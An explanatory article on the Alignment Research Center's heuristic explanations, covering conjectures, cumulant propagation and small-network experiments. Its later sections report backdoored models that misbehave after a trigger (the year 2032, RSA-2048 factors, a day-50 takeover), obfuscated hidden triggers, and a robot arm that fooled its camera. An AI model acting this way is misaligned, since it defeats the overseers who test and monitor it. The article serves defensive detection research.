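The main evidence for the conjecture is the record of mathematics, in which the Hadamard conjecture is a difficult case. It says that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of such tables falls below one at size 16 and then shrinks rapidly, yet mathematicians have built tables of many larger sizes. Their constructions explain those sizes, but ARC's researchers could find no simple reason why every multiple of 4 should work. They therefore have to believe that the Hadamard conjecture is either false or true for a reason nobody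 has found.

### A version about circuits

In 2025 ARC proposed a more precise version about reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. Take such a circuit on $3n$ bits, and let $P$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too, so a random circuit should have $P$ with a probability of only about $e^{-2^n}$. For $n = 10$ this is about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits have $P$ for a clear reason, such as the one that flips every bit. The conjecture says that there is a fast program, the verifier, that takes a circuit and an advice string and meets two conditions. For every circuit with $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept, and for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. ARC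 says that it might lose faith that networks are explainable and turn to other research if someone proved that no such verifier exists.

If the verifier had to be right about all circuits and not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. Many theoretical computer scientists doubt even the weaker version. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have $P$ by luck. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Refuting one of these stronger forms would therefore count against the original conjecture, unless the extra assumption is false.

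Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that good advice exists. Finding the advice could still take longer than checking every input.

### Why the finished network may not be enough

Someone could plant a hidden behavior in a network. For example, they could add a component that passes part of the input through a hard-to-reverse function and changes the network's output if the result matches a stored value. Nobody could work out the triggering input from the weights. If the person then scrambled the whole network with an obfuscator, nobody could even see that it makes a comparison. The Alignment Research Center concludes that analyzing finished weights is hopeless in the worst case. But anyone who watched the component being added would know about it.

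This argument rules out a method that works on every finished network. It does not show that networks from ordinary training contain anything so well hidden, and researchers have interpreted parts of many trained networks. ARC wants to cover the worst case so that its estimates hold even if training has, in effect, selected a network for its ability to mislead.

The history of a network can matter even if nobody has hidden anything. Suppose a program generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean for such networks. The chosen network need not contain any structure that explains this, because picking the highest of a million is enough to produce it. Knowing about the selection lets someone predict the high average, which they would have no reason to expect from the weights alone.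 ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses a similar case to argue that an estimator will sometimes have to trust the information it is given about a network's history, because there is no short way to check it from the weights.

### Building the explanation step by step

Training begins with random weights. The presumption of independence is reasonable at this point because the weights are independent of one another, so the first explanation can be nearly empty.

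The Alignment Research Center suggests giving the explanation a general form with free parameters. In the circuit that always outputs TRUE, the parameters were the choices of "same" or "different" for each pair of connections. For a network, they might belong to a statistical model of its activations. Each step of gradient descent changes the network's weights slightly and may add some structure. A second program then adjusts the explanation's parameters, also by gradient descent, to reduce the total surprise. This repeats until training ends, and the result is an explanation of the final network.

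Suppose two neurons each compute a weighted sum of the same 1,000 independent inputs of variance 1, each with its own random weights, scaled so that each sum has variance 1. At the start, the correlation between the sums is typically about 0.03 in size, so we can treat it as zero in the explanation. If a later neuron subtracts one sum from the other, the estimated variance of the difference is 2. If training then gradually makes the two lists of weights more alike, until the correlation reaches 0.9, the variance falls to $2 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$. If we update the correlation in the explanation after every training step, each correction is small. In this simple case we could also calculate the correlation from the finished weights, but there may be no such shortcut for relations that run through many layers.

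In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division for partly trained networks. They would treat the weights as the sum of a structured part, which training has selected to lower the loss, and a random part, to which the default assumptions still apply. They leave the details to future work.

It is also unclear how to write the structure down. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would determine all of AlphaZero's weights. This program describes the weights completely but is of little use to an estimator, because running it means repeating the whole training process. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should contain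 a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

### Whether the search would be affordable

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center argues that finding an explanation of a network's behavior might be no harder than finding the network. The simplest version assumes that the explanation is no larger than the network. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion weights, so an explanation of one of its behaviors could have up to 175 billion parameters. No person could read it, but a search long enough to find the weights by trial and error would also be long enough to find the explanation.

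Real training changes a network step by step rather than trying out complete networks, so the argument has to work for each step. A simple form of training would try random small changes to the weights and keep one that helps. If it takes 20 bits to specify a helpful change, this search needs about a million tries to find it. If the matching change to the explanation also takes at most 20 bits, another million tries should be enough to find that too. ARC thinks an argument for this kind of search could probably be extended to gradient descent, which is harder to analyze.

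But the assumption about size is false, as ARC itself points out. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbors are alive. The rules take only a couple of hundred bits to state, but a regularity in the grid might depend on the behavior of a particular pattern of 250 cells. The explanation would then be larger than the model it explains, and there is no limit to how much larger it could be.

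ARC's answer uses the glider, a pattern of five living cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders can make distant cells strongly correlated only if they appear often. If they do, a program that simulates random cells for as long as the model does will also find gliders. The search would then take no more compute than running the model, although the glider takes more bits to describe than the rules. ARC therefore replaces the false assumption with the conjecture that the compute needed to find an explanation is limited by the compute needed to find and run the network. ARC had no proof of this conjecture but knew of no clear counterexamples.

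A counterexample might come from the related problem of distinguishing two reasons for the same result. Fermat's test for primes raises a number $a$ to the power $n - 1$ and checks whether dividing by $n$ leaves remainder 1. If $n$ is prime, it passes for every $a$ that is not a multiple of $n$. But $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$ is not prime and still passes for every $a$ that shares no prime factor with it. Number theorists have devised better tests that detect such numbers, and ARC asks whether a program could derive such a test mechanically from a cruder one. If a program can't distinguish two reasons even when given the whole calculation, it probably can't find explanations specific enough to separate them.

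### Matching any method of estimation

*Competing with sampling* provides a standard for judging when an explanation is good enough, which ARC had lacked for years. If we run a network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of a single output. According to the matching sampling principle, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in about the same time, given a suitable explanation roughly no longer than the list of weights.

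The version about training adds a requirement that the explanation be findable. Let $T$ be the training program, which turns a random seed $s$ into weights. For every such program there should be a second program $E$ that turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant factor longer. If $M_{T(s)}(c, x)$ is the trained network's output, the estimator $G$ should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Bigl[\bigl(G(T(s), E(s), c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_{c,s}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\bigr].$$

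Here $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a random context that $E$ does not receive in advance. If there were no context, $E$ could calculate the average output and write it into the explanation. If $E$ takes as long as $T$, training takes twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC believes the principle because anything sampling can detect must come from structure or from luck, and an estimator can handle both. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might have a default estimate of 0.5 but a true average of 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. The difference might arise because several gates share an input, which the explanation can include. Or it might be due to luck, if only ten of the input bits affect the output and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only needs to list those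 ten bits, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations to get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that half of the rest give 1, and its typical error is still half that of 512 random samples.

The principle also seems to cover more sophisticated sampling methods. Any such method is a calculation that takes random numbers as input and whose average output is the quantity we want. Applying the principle to that calculation gives a mechanistic estimator at least as good as the sampling method. This argument has a technical gap, because the principle allows the estimator to depend on the calculation it is given.

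Wu and colleagues state the general conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match or exceed any estimation procedure, provided it has the network's training history or a description of how the weights were selected. They call the conjecture bold and illustrate it with two chess-playing networks. We would normally measure how often one beats the other by having them play, and 10,000 games would usually give the win rate to within a percentage point. If the conjecture is true, we could estimate the win rate equally well without playing any games, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of the two strategies.

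Their intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. This is persuasive if we already know the relevant structure. But sampling doesn't require knowing why one network does better than another, whereas a mechanistic estimator must work with the reasons, which could take a lot of computation to extract or use. So far, Wu and colleagues have proved guarantees only for networks with random weights, which have no training history to learn from.

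### Behavior that depends on facts about the world

GPT-2, an early language model, continues the word "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president of the United States. We could not derive this by analyzing the weights, so an explanation has to include it as a bare fact about the training data. But if we can include any regularity in this way, we could also include the fact that the network behaves well whenever it is prompted to, and we would then learn nothing about whether the good behavior is genuine.

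ARC does not plan to separate the two kinds of regularity by hand. The program that builds the explanation would have limited compute and a score that rewards explaining important behavior, so it would start with behavior that is both important and easy to explain. Gradient descent already does something similar when it trains a network, storing some facts individually and replacing others with a general rule, without anyone specifying which. ARC hopes that a well-designed score would lead the explanation to take the network's memorized facts as given and derive what the network works out from general rules.

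The comparison is limited because gradient descent can make this choice in whatever way lowers the loss, while the search for an explanation must also uncover a hidden motive for good behavior, even if that motive doesn't affect the network's performance. It must do so without wasting effort on the countless other details that don't affect performance either. Nobody has proposed a score that would achieve this.

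An explanation can also contain too much. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would have less total surprise. But a program that searched for such connections could use all its compute on physics the network never learned, and the compute it needed would no longer be related to the compute used in training. ARC proposes that an explanation needs to contain only as much as the network has learned. This standard has no precise definition and is hard to apply to the small networks ARC has studied. One of them finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it isn't clear what would count as knowledge in such a network.

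The difficulty grows when a network uses outside tools. If a language model solves problems by running Python code, its success depends partly on the Python interpreter, which is not in its weights. An explanation limited to what the model has learned about Python might show why the model should expect to succeed, but ARC wants to explain why it does succeed.

We expect to find food in a shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even if we know nothing about the suppliers. Explanations of a network that delegates work to people or other machines will also need steps that predict an outcome from competence and goals. But "it is competent and this is its goal" would be equally true of a system that reached the goal by cheating, so an explanation can't rely on such steps too heavily. ARC has no rule for how many to allow.

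For a time, ARC set these problems aside by studying networks trained on purely mathematical tasks, where in principle everything has an explanation. Its researchers have since accepted that realistic applications cannot avoid the problems, because any network that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. They still expect a working notion of explanation for the mathematical cases to make the problems easier to solve.

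One part of the difficulty is that nobody can deduce what inputs people will send to a network. The Alignment Research Center's newer, more specific proposal for this part is to learn the distribution of inputs from samples while still analyzing the network mechanistically. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the network to look good to us, whereas nothing has shaped the world that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

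This can also be more accurate than ordinary sampling. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and we want to know how often they exceed 3. The true rate is 0.135%. Counting the cases among 1,000 samples gives a typical error of 0.116 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. If we instead use the samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the rate from the normal distribution, the typical error is 0.014 percentage points. But this relies on knowing the general form of the distribution, which we don't know for questions to a chatbot. The method also doesn't settle which of the facts stored in the network an explanation should accept without a reason.

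Finding explanations during training is also difficult in practice. A language model spends much of its training learning to predict the next word of ordinary text, before anyone trains it for a particular job. During this phase, the only behavior to explain is its good predictions. The explanation would have to be general enough that a little further work could turn it into an explanation of any later behavior, just as a little further training turns the model into a useful assistant. ARC would also need access from the start of training. If a company builds its new system on a model it trained years earlier, there may be no record of how the model's structure arose, and ARC might have to ask the company to start again from random weights.

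## What has been estimated on actual networks

Networks with random weights are also where ARC's estimates have worked best so far. These estimates use cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2022 for circuits that add and multiply. The method carries a rough description of the distribution of values through the calculation, one step at a time, to estimate the average output without running any inputs through the circuit.

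### Tracking some cumulants and ignoring the rest

The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the part of a three-way average that the means and covariances leave unexplained. It equals the average product of three deviations from the mean:

$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\bigr],$$

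where $\mu_X$ is the mean of $X$, and so on. Each higher order likewise measures what the lower orders leave unexplained. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero. Cumulant propagation tracks some cumulants and treats all the others as zero, which extends the presumption of independence from pairs of quantities to larger groups.

Cumulants are easy to compute through addition, because the cumulants of a sum are sums of cumulants, but harder to compute through multiplication. Let $z$ be a normal random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose a circuit computes $a = z \cdot z$, then $b = a \cdot a$, then $c = b \cdot a$.

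| Gate | True mean | Estimate from means only | Estimate from means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = z^2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $b = z^4$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $c = z^6$ | 15 | 0 | 7 |

The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. For $a$ this gives $0 \times 0 + 1 = 1$. The variance of $a$ is 2, so the mean of $b$ is $1 \times 1 + 2 = 3$. The covariance of $b$ and $a$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathrm{Var}(a) + \kappa(a,a,a) = 4 + 8$, so the mean of $c$ is $3 \times 1 + 12 = 15$. An estimator that stops at covariances drops the third-order term $\kappa(a,a,a) = 8$ and gets 7. Tracking higher-order cumulants would recover the missing 8 but take more computation.

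A circuit with a million gates has about 500 billion covariances, so an argument can be a list of the ones worth tracking, and the estimator sets the rest to zero. In this form, cumulant propagation has five of the six properties that Christiano and colleagues want, lacking only respect for proofs.

### A negative variance

Take five quantities $y_1, \dots, y_5$, each with variance 1, and suppose the argument lists only the covariances between neighbors, which are all 0.9. The estimator then gives

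$$\mathrm{Var}(y_1 - y_2 + y_3 - y_4 + y_5) = 5 - 2 \times 4 \times 0.9 = -2.2,$$

although a variance cannot be negative. The mistake is in the covariances missing from the list. Since $y_1$ and $y_3$ are both so closely related to $y_2$, their own covariance must be at least 0.62, so zero is an impossible guess.

A better default assumes that the correlation shrinks with distance, to $0.9^2$ for quantities two places apart, $0.9^3$ for three, and so on. The maximum-entropy distribution gives these values, which raise the estimate to about $+1$. A program can calculate them quickly for a chain like this one.

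Nobody knows how to extend this repair to higher cumulants. Suppose $X$ has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100 and an unknown sixth cumulant, and its odd cumulants are zero. If we set the sixth cumulant to zero, the estimate for the average of $(100X - X^3)^2$ is negative, which is impossible for the average of a square. Maximum entropy doesn't help because no distribution with these known cumulants has the most entropy. We can always get closer to the entropy of a normal distribution by making the extreme values rarer and larger, which sends the sixth cumulant to infinity.

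Christiano and colleagues reject replacing negative estimates with zero because this discards everything the calculation found and amounts to assuming that the untracked terms exactly cancel the tracked ones.

### Random networks

In a wide network with random weights, ignoring high-order cumulants causes little error. Each neuron adds up many weakly related inputs, so by the central limit theorem the sum is close to normal, and its higher cumulants are small.

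Wu and colleagues study networks with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each. They draw the weights independently from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$, and the inputs are independent normal random numbers. The estimator receives the exact weights of one network and must estimate that network's average output. Much of the earlier theory averaged over all random networks, so it gave the same prediction for each of them.

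Passing means and covariances through a table of weights $W$ is exact: the means $\mu$ become $W\mu$, and the covariances $\Sigma$ become $W\Sigma W^\top$. The activation function needs an approximation. Suppose two neurons have inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance $\rho$. If the inputs are jointly normal, the covariance of the ReLU outputs is

$$\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \dots$$

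For $\rho = 0.1$, the first term gives 0.025, and the exact value is 0.0258. In a wide network, most pairs of neurons have a covariance of only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the first term is enough. But for a neuron paired with itself, $\rho = 1$, and the first term gives a variance of 0.25 when the true value is 0.34, so the estimator has to calculate variances separately. When the team removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

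Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$, and each run takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, so the total number of operations is of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach the same error with order $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations if it stores the higher cumulants in compressed form.

The theorem applies to networks of fixed depth in the limit of large width, so it doesn't determine how wide a network must be before the advantage appears. It averages the squared error over the random choice of weights, so the estimate for an individual network may be worse. The target error must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although the team expects to be able to extend the proof.

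The team tested its method on ReLU networks, comparing its estimates with averages over $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random inputs. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

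The estimator's main weakness is deep networks. The team conjectures that if it tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of depth $L$ and width $n$, its squared error grows like $(L/n)^K$, and the measurements roughly agree. At $K = 3$, doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by eight, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. The estimator also has trouble with narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

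These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the method still did better with two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller or absent. The team attributes this difference mostly to inefficient code.

The same paper tests rare events by replacing the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability. The estimator used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, which would usually miss an event much rarer than 1 in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than that, the estimator's typical error was under 30% of the probability. It was more accurate than every alternative until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer, and beyond that no method did much better than always estimating zero. The next most accurate method used samples to estimate the same cumulants up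 to third order, so calculating them from the weights instead improved the estimate.

The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can also use it in place of a sampled loss. The team trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with the same computation per step. One possible reason is that sampling errors are independent from step to step and tend to cancel, while the estimator's errors are systematic. Another is that the guarantees apply only to random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Wu and colleagues point out that in 2022 Fischer and co-authors had already trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits using a version with only means and covariances.

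The experiments on random networks test only the starting point of the larger program, which is the estimator's default assumptions. These networks have hardly any structure, so the estimator receives no argument about it. The results show that the default assumptions can beat sampling in the setting that suits them best, but the experiments do not test whether the estimator can revise its estimate when training creates relations among the neurons.

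### A transformer that finds the largest number

A trained network does contain such relations. Gross and his co-authors wrote proofs about one such network, a small transformer that reads four numbers and outputs the largest. Gabriel Wu, a visitor to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and not the Wu of the random-network paper, drafted a heuristic explanation of the same network. According to ARC, his explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates each small error instead of allowing for the worst case.

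The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. This supports the view that the proofs lose accuracy by allowing for errors that mostly cancel. But the test is easy to pass, because the network is almost always right and the cubic proof guarantees only about 95% accuracy. Guessing 100% without looking at the weights would also have beaten the proof. A more informative test would be to damage the weights by varying amounts and check whether the estimates track the drop in accuracy.

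### Rare outputs of small language models

Language models are a harder case. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They generated inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and drew each token independently. The task was to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next.

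The target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured with 4.3 billion runs. Each method was limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. They use the model's gradients to draw inputs that are more likely to produce the target token, then weight each input to correct for the change in distribution. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, each appearance of that input counts as 1/1,000.

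A third method relies on the presumption of independence. It records the activations just before the model's last step and splits each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 runs. The real samples will contain six or seven unusual values of each part, but probably none in which both are unusual. Recombining them gives about 43 such cases in 4.3 billion, or 1 in 100 million, which is the correct probability if the parts really are independent.

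The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally performed better. But the importance sampling methods are not explanatory, because they find and count inputs that trigger the output without tracing why the model responds as it does. They also fail if nobody can find such inputs. The recombination method is only partly deductive, since it derives the effect of the model's last step from the weights but relies on samples for everything before that.

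The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton's rule penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high, and the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite. Many of the estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

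In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeat the task with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so it needs no such adjustment. They find that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tends to overestimate. Real activations contain extreme values, and two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

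Their own method sets increasingly high levels for the target token's score, estimates the chance of passing each level given the one before, and multiplies the results. Eight stages with a chance of 1/10 each give 1 in 100 million. The method fits the activations with a distribution that allows for extreme values, rather than assuming independence. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, it beats the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly ties on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, recombination can do better because it errs toward overestimates. That is a reason to use recombination for a cautious audit, though its independence assumption is no more accurate.

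### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center published a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. *AlgZoo* describes three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each of these networks reads the numbers one at a time and updates a few neurons after each one.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
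|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. An ideal version of the 10-parameter network would compute $x_1 - x_0$ and choose a position by its sign. The trained version computes $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. The network is always right in four of these regions. The other two lie along the line where the numbers are equal, and there $a_0$ and $a_1$ agree only to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer slightly to one side of the line. It answers wrongly between the line and the switch, which covers about 1/13,000 of all directions in the plane, very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed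 tens of thousands of runs to match this estimate.

The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs and sizes of weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the four safe regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection that went into training, and such a match is its standard for a full understanding.

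The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling.

Researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Others compare the latest number with the maximum of a list that leaves out one earlier entry. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and nobody has shown that they work the same way. The approximations also leave errors that the researchers have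 not accounted for.

So there is a partial account of the mechanism but no good estimate of the accuracy. Sampling is hard to beat here because the network takes so little computation to run. Ten thousand runs take about 29 million multiplications and usually give the accuracy to within a quarter of a percentage point. ARC has made the network a public challenge, and writes that it would consider matching sampling on most of its larger models "a major research breakthrough". To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies.

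### The distance to frontier models

GPT-3, released in 2020, has about 400 million times as many weights as the network in ARC's challenge. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC considers fully understanding its small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones.

Other obstacles remain besides network size. Every experiment here drew its inputs from a distribution that someone could write down, unlike the text that people send to a chatbot. The theorem about random networks does not cover attention, which modern language models use. Even for plain random networks, Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or as the target error shrinks while the width stays fixed. For trained networks, nobody has yet shown how to turn a record of the training into an estimate.

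## What a heuristic explanation is meant to be used for

Estimating a small network's accuracy is practice for harder tasks, since anyone can measure accuracy by running the network. ARC wants to use heuristic explanations for three tasks where running the network is not enough.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | What the estimator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare failures | A network, a program that recognizes disasters, a distribution of inputs, an explanation | The probability of a disaster | Get very small probabilities roughly right |
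| Checking for the same reason | An explanation of good behavior on trusted inputs, one new input | A warning if the explanation does not cover the new input | Work out what follows from the explanation alone |
| Safe distillation | An explanation of why a fast network agrees with a slow, trusted one, a record of the fast one's calculation | An estimate of the slow network's output | Relate two networks that may work differently |

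### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a network fails disastrously on one input in a billion. The probability that $n$ random runs include no failure is

$$(1 - 10^{-9})^n \approx e^{-n/10^9}.$$

A million runs would therefore have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a failure. For a 95% chance of seeing even one, a tester needs 3 billion runs, which would take 95 years at one run per second. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, or 100 billion runs. Yet *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, notes that people query language models billions of times a day. A failure this rare could therefore happen daily.

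ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an engineering assistant $M$ that suggests an action for each project description $x$. A second network, the catastrophe detector $C$, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. Running $C$ on every suggestion would cost too much, so the aim is to estimate

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\bigl(C(M(x)) = 1\bigr).$$

Developers usually reduce this risk by having a team search for inputs that cause a disaster and training the network until those inputs no longer do. This fails if the team cannot find any. An estimator could assess the risk without such an example. Suppose $C$ flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and analysis of $M$ shows that the action is extreme in each respect for one input in 100. If these events are independent, the estimate is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. With an estimator, the team could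 describe a broad distribution of suspicious inputs, and training could lower the estimated risk across that distribution.

The estimated probability of failure depends on the input distribution. *Low probability estimation* describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failures might be extremely rare on today's inputs and common in 2032. ARC hopes to catch such a model through the rare cases where it gets the year wrong. If it wrongly detected 2032 once in a trillion runs, its failure rate on today's inputs would be about $10^{-12}$. A harmless model would be far less likely to produce a complicated, destructive plan by accident, so even a rough estimate could be enough to distinguish the two.

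The estimate must still be accurate relative to the size of the probability. An error of 0.001 hardly matters for an accuracy of 95%, but it would make an estimate of a $10^{-12}$ risk useless. Wu and colleagues' theorem about random networks bounds only the absolute error. In experiments on small language models, the method based on independence beat ordinary sampling but not searches for inputs that trigger the output. ARC also does not yet know how to build a catastrophe detector that catches most disasters without ruling out useful models.

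Even an accurate estimate of the probability that a model will misbehave could be too small to help with training. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them. A random number of the right length has a probability of about $10^{-308}$ of being one of the two factors, so the estimate would provide almost no training signal.

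### A familiar picture for an unfamiliar reason

A catastrophe detector cannot help if the disaster looks like a success. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that very accurately predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. We might use the model to choose a plan for guarding the diamond. But the predicted video could look the same whether the diamond stays in the vault or a thief takes it and tampers with the cameras. The model may have computed which of these will happen in order to predict the video, in which case it has latent knowledge that the video does not reveal. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such information.

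We could train the model to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using cases where we know the answer. In all of those cases, though, a person watching the video would also answer correctly. Training therefore can't distinguish a model that outputs what it has computed about the diamond from one that outputs what a viewer would believe, because their answers differ only when someone has fooled the viewer.

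A simple version of this problem has already occurred. In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera would expose this trick, but a more capable system might fool both cameras.

ARC proposes to check whether the model's prediction has its usual cause. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the predicted video shows the diamond in place and 0 otherwise. The check has three steps:

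1. Collect a set $D$ of trusted inputs, for which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find arguments $\Pi$ that explain the predictions on these inputs, so that $G(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)] \mid \Pi)$ is close to the true average.
3. For a new input $x^*$ with $f(x^*) = 1$, compute $G(f(x^*) \mid \Pi)$. If the result is well below 1, issue a warning.

We already know that $f(x^*)$ is 1. The third step tests whether the usual reasons are enough to predict it.

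For example, a diamond normally looks the same from one video frame to the next because light reflects off atoms that hardly move. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, and the original explanation no longer applies. It would not apply even to a perfect copy, because it relies on small disturbances being unable to dislodge the atoms, and the swap is a large disturbance that the thief carefully arranged to leave no trace.

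A simpler method would look for unusual activations. Neyman objects that this treats all differences as equally important, although some affect behavior far more than others. The relevant difference might also appear only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three. An explanation should identify which features matter.

The check might also catch a model that waits before doing harm. In an interview, Filan asks Mark Xu about a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Its reasoning on day 50 is arguably the same as before, so the check might not find anything unusual. Xu replies that an explanation of the model's good behavior during training has to include that the test "is it before day 50?" always came out true. The test comes out false on day 50, so the explanation fails. We would get a warning without knowing what the model was planning. But a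 harmless model that had only seen dates before 2024 could trigger a similar warning on January 1, 2024.

### False alarms and contaminated data

Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. After a million trusted examples, he expects a false alarm only about once in a million inputs. This requires the examples to cover nearly all the mechanisms the model uses. If the model used a billion equally common mechanisms, a million examples would cover at most 0.1% of them, and about 99.9% of new inputs would involve a mechanism absent from the examples.

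The trusted inputs may also include a little tampering, which a full explanation would cover too, so ARC suggests testing the new input against partial explanations. Suppose we are confident that tampering accounts for less than 1% of the trusted cases, and the explanation contains three mechanisms that account for 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of them. Without the third mechanism, the explanation still covers 99.5%, so we treat any new input that depends on the third as suspicious. Without the second, it would cover only 70.5%, so the second cannot consist entirely of tampering.

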